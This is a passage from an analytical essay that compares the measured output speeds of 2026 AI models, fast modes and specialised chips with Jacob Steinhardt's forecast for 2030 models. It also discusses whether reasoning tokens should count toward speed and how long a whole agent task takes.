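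But these prices are weak evidence about cost. Anthropic sold its first fast mode at half price until February 16, so the same speed-up cost customers three times the standard rate one day and six times the next. Fast mode also has its own usage limits, and the high price may partly be a way to ration scarce capacity. Customers in a hurry will pay more, whatever the service costs to run. Even the standard price includes an unknown profit margin, so a doubled price doesn't mean the service costs twice as much to run.

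The companies don't publish how their fast modes work. The software engineer Sean Goedecke infers that Anthropic runs smaller batches, and that OpenAI used specialised chips for an early fast option, which ran a less capable model. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the chip designer Reiner Pope why customers pay six times as much for 2.5 times the speed, Pope also pointed to batch size. Steinhardt's method uses smaller batches but also spreads the model over more chips.

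Cost also depends on demand. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost of running a model fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. A fast mode with few customers may therefore be expensive to run because it receives too few requests to use the chips' full capacity.

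## How does the forecast compare with the models of 2026?

By November 2026, the strongest public models already wrote faster than Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030. The speeds come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models and ranks them on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and factual knowledge. Like McKinney's slope, its output speed excludes the wait before an answer begins, so multiplying tokens per second by 60 and dividing by 500 converts it directly to Steinhardt's scale.

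The table draws on four sources from Artificial Analysis: *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* for the top-ranked model, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) for two Google models, *GPT-6 Astra* for OpenAI's model, and *Claude Fable 5.1* for Anthropic's previous flagship. The word after each model's name is its effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

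| Model | Date in 2026 | Index score | Tokens per second | Multiple of human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | November | 65 | 103 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 18 November | 61 | 110 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 18 November | 60 | 57 | 6.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | Late November | 57 | 45 | 5.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | October or early November | 50 | 62 | 7.5 |

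Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, second and gives its scores and prices, but not its speed.

All five models are between Steinhardt's median forecast of 5 times human speed and the top of his range, 20 times. GPT-6 Astra is only just above the median. At Steinhardt's most cautious conversion ratio, two tokens per word, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon fall below the median, to 3.6 and 4.5 times human speed, while Claude Fable 5.2 stays well above it at 8.1.

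Measured speeds also change over time. An earlier Korean edition of Artificial Analysis' GPT-6 Astra page, from October or early November, shows 71 tokens per second, or 8.5 times the human rate, compared with 45 a few weeks later. Claude Fable 5.2 may slow down too. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic promised up to 30 percent more speed than Fable 5.1, but the new model's 103 tokens per second is about 50 percent above the best reading for the old one. If new models are fast partly because they have few users, some of that lead will disappear. But customers can pay double for a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times faster. At 2.5 times its measured speed, Fable 5.2 would produce about 260 tokens per second, or 31 times the human rate, which is above the top of Steinhardt's range.

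The speed of models in 2030 is still uncertain. Developers could use the next few years' hardware gains to run larger models instead of faster ones. OpenAI also does not publish the size of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much of its speed comes from better hardware and how much comes from its being a smaller model than Steinhardt had in mind.

### The fastest systems

Steinhardt estimates that an owner who pays extra could run GPT-2030 at 125 times human speed, which is about 1,040 tokens per second. Mercury 2, a text-diffusion model from the company Inception, has exceeded that speed. A text-diffusion model starts from a rough version of a whole passage and revises many tokens in each pass. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which republishes data from Artificial Analysis, lists Mercury 2 at 1,075 tokens per second on 7 June, or 129 times the human rate.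 Despite the title, this is serial speed, not throughput. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed it at 939 tokens per second, below Steinhardt's figure. The next fastest model in that comparison ran at 436.

None of the four fastest models in July was among the four that Artificial Analysis ranked highest for intelligence. At a thousand tokens per second, a diffusion model may also take fewer sequential reasoning steps than an ordinary model, because tokens produced in the same pass can't build on each other's finished versions.

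Other companies get their speed from unusual chips. Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer and puts memory beside the arithmetic units, which avoids much of the traffic between chips that limits ordinary hardware. In August 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on these processors to a small group of customers, under the name Ultrafast. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, puts its speed at up to 750 tokens per second, or 90 times the human rate. This figure is a maximum from the chip's maker, but even a much lower typical speed would be fast compared with Erdil's simulation, where no model exceeded 215 tokens per second on H100s.

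GPT-5.6 Sol is also far more capable than the other speed leaders. It ranked in the top four in July, and on 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it six points below GPT-6 Astra, which then shared first place with Claude Fable 5.1. A model near the top of the rankings can therefore reach more than two-thirds of Steinhardt's higher figure, though it does so with a different kind of chip rather than the extra tiling he had in mind.

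Smaller models run faster on the same hardware. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which the leading models of 2026 have long surpassed, has run on Cerebras chips at 1,500 tokens per second. That is 180 times the human rate and eight times Erdil's maximum for a Llama model of that size on H100s. The cloud company Gimlet plans to combine Cerebras processors with ordinary graphics chips and send each phase of a model's work to whichever suits it best. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a goal of up to 3,000 tokens per second, twice the Llama model's speed.

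### Gwern's case for much higher speeds

The Llama figure comes from Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay about the technology of 2025. In a demonstration, the Llama model finished a task in 1.5 seconds, 20 times faster than usual, and Gwern argues that this is far from the limit. Programmers could design languages in which a whole program takes a few tokens. Developers could shorten a model's reasoning or train the model to do the same work in a few forward passes. Engineers could run chips at higher clock speeds with more aggressive cooling, or wire one model's parameters permanently into a chip. With all these changes combined, Gwern would not be surprised to see the task take 10 milliseconds, another 150-fold gain.

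Nobody has tried combining a model that reasons in fewer steps with a chip that has the model wired into it. The gains may overlap, since fewer steps leave less for a faster chip to speed up. Such a chip would also go out of date quickly, given that Gemini 4 Neon was the fourth model Google had released in seven weeks. Still, the essay makes a good case that the speeds of models now on sale reflect what companies choose to build, not a physical limit.

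Several of Gwern's proposals could make a model faster without raising its tokens per second. For example, a model whose tokens each carry a whole line of code could finish a program sooner while producing fewer tokens per second.

### Should reasoning tokens count?

When Steinhardt took his measurements, GPT-4 began its visible answer almost at once, but today's leading models can reason for minutes first. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs. Claude Sonnet 5* reported that Fable 5.1, at its highest setting, took 300 seconds to begin answering. A 500-token answer then took another 7 seconds. At its output speed of 67 tokens per second, the model could have produced about 20,000 reasoning tokens during the wait, or 40 for each token of the answer.

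Fable 5.1 ran at 8 times human speed counting every token, including reasoning, but at only 0.2 times human speed counting just the answer. It took 307 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer, or 98 tokens per minute. Excluding reasoning makes less difference on longer jobs, where models also write code and commands. On the Intelligence Index tasks, Fable 5.1 used 47,000 of its 78,000 output tokens for reasoning, so excluding them would cut its speed from 8 times the human rate to about 3 times.

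The gap between the two counts depends heavily on how much a user asks the model to think. The next table shows GPT-6 Astra at each effort setting, with the answer-only figure calculated for a 500-token answer.

| Effort | Tokens per second | Multiple, all tokens | Wait before answer, seconds | Multiple, answer only | Minutes per Index task | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 5.9 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 43 |
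| Medium | 46 | 5.5 | 6 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 52 |
| High | 48 | 5.8 | 37 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 55 |
| Xhigh | 47 | 5.6 | 97 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 55 |
| Max | 45 | 5.4 | 200 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 57 |

The argument for counting all of a model's tokens, including reasoning tokens, is that Steinhardt's baseline is the rate at which people think in words, rather than speak or write them. Reasoning tokens are a model's closest equivalent to that inner speech.

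The argument for counting only the answer is that the user cares about nothing else. If a model doubled its reasoning without improving its answer, its token speed would stay the same but the user would wait twice as long. But human speed would then have to be measured the same way. Suppose an expert needs an hour to think through a question and write a reply of 375 words, or about 500 tokens. That is about 6 words per minute, less than a fiftieth of Steinhardt's baseline, and a model that answers equally well in 307 seconds is about 12 times faster than the expert. The figure of 0.2 times human speed comes from comparing the model's finished answers with a person's unspoken thoughts.

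A comparison with 380 words per minute should include all tokens. It then measures how fast a model produces words, but it doesn't measure how soon the model solves a problem.

### How long does a whole task take?

Token speed can have little effect on time per task. The table for GPT-6 Astra shows that the model writes at nearly the same rate at every setting, but takes six times as long per task at the highest setting as at the lowest because it writes five times as many tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 writes more than twice as fast as GPT-6 Astra, but takes 44 minutes per task to GPT-6 Astra's 19 because it writes about five times as many tokens. Faster output does shorten tasks when the number of tokens is about the same. Gemini 4 Neon uses 15 percent more tokens than Gemini 4 Carbon, but finishes in 21 minutes while Carbon takes 36.

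Artificial Analysis times only the models, so these figures can't show how much faster models are than people. Neither can the times that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for OSWorld 2.0, a test of whether an AI agent can operate a computer. In simulations of how long the tasks would take, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. OpenAI also promises that GPT-6 Astra can do many everyday chores, such as searching for an apartment, faster than the user could. Testing that would require timing people and agents on the same chores and checking that the results were equally good.

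Failures make the agents slower than their average times suggest. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one and each retry is equally likely to succeed, GPT-6 Astra needs about 55 minutes for every OSWorld task it completes, and GPT-5.6 Sol needs 114. These estimates leave out the time someone needs to check which attempts failed.

An agent spends part of its time waiting as well. A simple formula separates the parts:

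time = n / v + w

Here n is the number of tokens the agent writes, including those for failed attempts, v is its serial speed, and w is the time it spends waiting for other software, experiments and people. For example, a job might need 100,000 tokens and 30 minutes of waiting for tests. At 50 tokens per second, the agent writes for 33 minutes and finishes in 63 minutes. At 750 tokens per second, which is 15 times as fast, it writes for 2 minutes and finishes in 32 minutes, about half the total time.

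OpenAI's agents finished the website tasks in the Mind2Web test 1.9 times as fast as before. OpenAI credits this partly to GPT-6 Astra and partly to changes in Codex, the software through which the model operates a computer.

Steinhardt named three limits on treating GPT2030 as a faster human worker: it would have a different profile of skills, experiments would still take time and money, and it might not be able to work alone for long. He guessed that it would need human oversight every several hours. If those are hours of work at a human pace, a faster model would need checking more often. A model at 12 times human speed would finish five hours' work in 25 minutes, and one at 90 times would finish it in just over 3 minutes. Unless reviewers also get faster or check less often, the model would lose most of the time it saves waiting for them.

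### Is there still a reason to stop near 5 times?

Steinhardt's reason, diminishing practical benefit, is weak for agents because they write almost entirely for themselves and for other software. If an agent needs 50,000 tokens to finish a task, writing them takes 20 minutes at 5 times human speed, and a user would notice the difference if it took two minutes instead.

Companies seem to think customers will pay for this speed. Cerebras advertises Ultrafast for "time-sensitive, mission-critical work", and Gimlet lists AI agents among the uses for its planned service. Both ventures are at an early stage, so they are better evidence of sellers' hopes than of demand.

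The standard versions of the leading models run at 45 to 110 tokens per second, not far above Steinhardt's 42. Cost explains these speeds at least as well as his reasoning does. They are similar to Erdil's best-value speeds for H100s, which are 61 to 128 tokens per second. Providers may have ended up near Steinhardt's number because going faster on ordinary chips is expensive, even though their customers could use the speed.

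The benefit of extra speed eventually shrinks. Gwern doubts that anyone will need complicated programs in milliseconds when tens of milliseconds would do, except perhaps in contests such as high-frequency trading, where the slightly faster side can win most of the trades. For ordinary work, the formula above suggests that extra token speed stops mattering much once an agent spends more time waiting than writing. In the example with 30 minutes of tests, the agent reaches that point at about 56 tokens per second, or 6.7 times human speed. With only one minute of waiting, it reaches that point at about 1,700 tokens per second, or 200 times human speed.
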